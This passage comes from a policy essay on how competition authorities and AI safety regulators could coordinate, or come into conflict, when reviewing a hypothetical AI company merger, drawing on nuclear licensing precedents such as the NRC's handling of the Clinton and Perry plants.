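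American merger law partly covers this situation with the failing-firm defence. The companies must show that Larch will soon be unable to pay its debts, that it could not reorganise in bankruptcy, and that it looked in good faith for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. Courts rarely accept the defence. Larch might also have a bidder that would do less harm to competition but has poor security, and merger law would not treat the poor security as a reason to prefer Northgate. The safety regulator could help by telling the court which bidders it would approve, because a buyer that could not legally receive the weights is not a real alternative.

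If the safety decision takes precedence over the competition decision, the law has to specify whether this applies to approvals as well as refusals. Existing rules that give security precedence mostly let governments add obstacles to a merger, although a British minister can sometimes direct the CMA not to impose one. Letting a safety approval override merger law would be a much bigger step. Northgate could then monopolise an important market because a regulator with no duty to consider customers was satisfied with its data centres.

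A court can settle the conflict only if the legislature has told it which duty comes first. In the United States, the competition authority would have to prove its case to a judge, while Northgate would probably have to challenge a safety refusal in a separate case. The first judge would ask whether the sale harmed competition, and the second whether the regulator had acted within its powers and on sufficient evidence. Both authorities could win, leaving the conflict unresolved.

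### When the conditions conflict

A conflict between remedies is harder to spot, because both authorities have approved the sale. Suppose Northgate intends to offer Larch's model only on its own cloud. The competition authority requires Northgate to license the weights to two rival cloud companies to protect competition between clouds, but the safety regulator forbids any copy outside Larch's two existing sites because it could be stolen. Northgate cannot obey both orders, so the deal fails.

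Each authority has a good reason. With its own copy, a rival could adapt the model and keep selling it even if Northgate became hostile. But if each rival kept the weights at two sites, the number of sites would rise from two to six and, on the earlier assumption, the yearly chance of a theft would rise from about 4% to about 11%. Two more companies would also have staff who could misuse the model.

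The authorities should ask what the rivals need the weights for, since another remedy may serve the same purpose.

- **Access through an interface.** The rivals' customers send requests to the model, which stays on Larch's systems. This creates no new copies, but Northgate could slow the service or study its rivals' traffic, so somebody would have to monitor it.
- **Locked copies.** The rivals run the model on hardware designed to stop them from extracting the weights. They depend less on Northgate, but the safety regulator has to trust the hardware and inspect more sites.
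- **A sale of the cluster.** Another cloud company buys Larch's 100,000 chips, which gives developers a second supplier. Nobody else needs the weights, but this does little for customers who want Larch's model on another cloud.

Interface access looks like the best starting point. The competition authority can add a licence later if Northgate abuses its position, whereas the safety regulator can't reliably recall copies that have spread. This is some reason to favour safety when the two remedies are otherwise close, but not to reject every licence. If an older model posed little danger and rivals badly needed it, refusing a licence could be the more serious mistake.

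If the law lets the safety condition prevail, it must also let the competition authority reconsider its approval. Otherwise the authority would have cleared the sale in exchange for a licence that Northgate never had to grant. In the parallel calendar, the authorities would find the conflict between days 300 and 330, before either had made a final decision. A rule requiring joint conditions would make them draft a single list in those 30 days, and the law would need to specify who decides if they fail to do so.

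Conditions that fit together at first can conflict later. Northgate might promise to supply three rival developers with chips for five years, and the safety regulator might then find that one of them was training a dangerous model. The supply condition should let Northgate cut off a competitor when the regulator orders it to, but not whenever Northgate itself has a safety concern. A temporary exception of, say, 72 hours would let Northgate suspend supply in an emergency while the regulator decided.

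### Passing information without sharing the decision

The authorities could avoid many of these disputes by exchanging evidence early. Neither needs a vote in the other's decision to do this.

Nuclear law has required such reports for decades, and the duty remained after the NRC's own competition reviews ended. Section 105b of the Atomic Energy Act, as quoted in the NRC's *Kansas Gas and Electric Company, et al. (Wolf Creek Generating Station)* (1999), requires the NRC to report promptly to the attorney general any information that a use of atomic energy appears to violate the antitrust laws or "to restrict free competition in private enterprise". The NRC therefore does not have to prove a violation before it reports.

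In 1976 a group of Florida cities asked for an antitrust hearing about three reactors belonging to Florida Power and Light. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing board refused, and the commissioners declined to review the case. But according to the NRC's 2007 plan for handling competition conditions, the commissioners ordered their staff to send the cities' allegations and any related evidence to the attorney general, who could act on them.

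A court case can also bring information back to the safety regulator. Under section 105a, if a court finds that a licensee broke antitrust law in its licensed activity, the NRC may suspend or revoke the licence. By 2007 only one section 105a case had come before the commissioners. The Florida cities brought it in 1978, after an appeals court found that the company had conspired to divide up the electricity market. They withdrew it when they settled. The NRC had no programme to follow antitrust court cases against licensees and relied on others to tell it about them.

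The EU AI Act has a similar duty, but it is too slow for a merger review. Under article 74(2), national market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems on sale in the EU, must report every year to the Commission and national competition authorities. The reports cover any findings that "may be of potential interest" for competition law, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*. The Commission's in-depth review of a merger can begin after 25 working days, so an annual report could easily arrive after the decision.

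An early draft of the act required these reports "without delay". The final version kept that phrase for bank supervisors, who should tell the European Central Bank about findings that may matter for its own supervision. Competition authorities need information just as quickly while a merger is pending.

The duty would also not cover most of what matters about Larch, because the AI Office, not the national authorities, supervises general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains. The Office's staff might talk to their colleagues in the Commission's competition department, but article 74(2) does not require them to, nor does it require competition authorities to tell safety officials what they find.

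In the Northgate case, the competition authority would probably have the more useful documents. Its second request could obtain Northgate's integration plans, including the list of jobs to cut and data centres to use. The safety regulator would know which other companies could guard the weights, and therefore which remedies were realistic.

American law keeps merger filings confidential. In 1985 two federal appeals courts held that the FTC could not share them even with state attorneys general investigating the same deals. Companies often sign waivers that let agencies share information, and Northgate would usually have a reason to sign one, because otherwise it might have to produce the same documents twice. It would have less reason if it was telling the competition authority that rivals would get wide access to the model and telling the safety regulator that hardly anyone would. Sharing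 matters most in that case, so a statute should permit it without the company's consent.

An agreement between the authorities should then list what information each may request, limit its use to the review, and require a record of everyone who sees it. The competition authority needs to know whether a rival's data centre is secure enough, but it does not need a description of the weak points, which would be valuable to thieves. Article 74 of the EU act similarly puts everything the market surveillance authorities obtain under the act's confidentiality rules.

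Some advice can be public. Nuclear News' *Vistra gets $4.2B DOE loan for planned uprates in Ohio, Pennsylvania* reports that in 2023 the Justice Department filed a 16-page comment urging FERC to look carefully at the power company Vistra's purchase of Energy Harbor, which owned Perry. The department was worried about higher wholesale electricity prices. A public comment lets the companies and their customers respond to the same evidence that FERC receives.

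### What happens to conditions on a later sale

A condition that works for Northgate may make no sense for the next owner of Larch. The NRC has faced this problem whenever a reactor with competition conditions in its licence changed hands. Its 2007 plan treats such conditions as belonging to the licensee, not the plant, because they were imposed in response to a particular company's past conduct. Since the Wolf Creek decision, the NRC has not added new conditions at a transfer, so it chooses whether to keep, change or delete the existing ones.

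At Clinton it deleted them. Illinois Power sold the plant to AmerGen, a company owned half by the Pennsylvania utility PECO and half by British Energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave these reasons:

- AmerGen had no connection with Illinois Power and no record of anticompetitive conduct.
- Both its owners were outside Illinois Power's market.
- Some of the conditions required the licensee to carry other companies' electricity, and AmerGen had no transmission lines.

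The same order imposed new conditions suited to the buyer. Americans had to hold AmerGen's top posts, and the company could not materially change who decided safety issues without the NRC's consent. It also had to start with at least $210 million set aside for dismantling the plant.

The second reason for deleting the competition conditions did not hold for long. In September 1999, two months before the NRC's order, PECO had agreed to merge with Unicom, whose utility served Chicago. The next transfer application, described in the Federal Register, would move PECO's half of AmerGen into a generating company of the merged group. By the time of the NRC's *Order Approving Transfer of License and Conforming Amendment* (2009), AmerGen belonged entirely to Exelon, the group formed by the merger. There is no sign that small utilities suffered, and they had FERC's transmission rules to protect them.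 But the NRC had judged the buyer by where its owners did business at the time, even though PECO had already agreed to a merger that would change this.

The NRC kept the conditions at Perry after companies had fought over them for years. Judge Wald recounts in *City of Cleveland, Ohio, et al* that the plant's owners had asked the NRC to suspend the conditions and gone to court when it refused. In 1996 Cleveland, which has its own electricity utility, petitioned the NRC, accusing the owners of violating the conditions, according to the NRC's *Issuance of Director's Decision Under 10 CFR Sec. 2.206*.

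In 2005 the owners, all part of the FirstEnergy group, moved Perry to a sister company that only generated power. The licence conditions did not change, but the new owner had no transmission lines. The NRC's staff accepted that the new owner did not appear able to carry a neighbour's power on its own, but approved the transfer anyway. American Municipal Power-Ohio and the City of Cleveland argued in their *Request for Clarification* (2006) that this suspended some of the conditions in practice, and they wanted the whole FirstEnergy group to remain bound.

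They had already asked FERC for the same thing, but FERC had declined to rule because it thought the question belonged to the NRC. On 31 January 2006 the five NRC commissioners voted unanimously that the two lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case, and closed the case, according to the transcript of the NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2006). As a result, neither agency answered the question. A law with two reviewers needs a rule for this situation as well as for open conflict, such as a duty on the second agency to answer any question the first has referred to it.

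The conditions remain in the licence, even though the plant has since passed to Vistra. The NRC's *Renewed Facility Operating License*, issued in July 2025 and valid until November 2046, requires both the plant's owner and its operator to obey them. But FirstEnergy kept the local power lines and is no longer a licensee. A condition can therefore stay in a licence for decades without binding the company that would have to carry it out.

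Under the NRC's plan, staff should check whether a transfer between related companies is a way to escape a condition. They should also ask for the Justice Department's views when the parties want to change or delete a condition, unless the buyer clearly has no connection with the seller. An AI regulator should not copy that exception, because an unrelated buyer may have market power of its own or be about to merge with a company that does.

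Suppose Northgate sells Larch four years later but keeps the cluster. If the duty to supply chips to rivals bound only Larch, it would have no practical effect, like the conditions at Perry. Each condition should bind whoever controls the thing needed to fulfil it, including that company's affiliates. Northgate would then have the supply duty because it kept the chips, and the limit on copies would bind whoever controls the weights. If Northgate had also promised not to use its customers' orders to help Larch, that promise could end once the sale was complete and Northgate no longer owned a developer.
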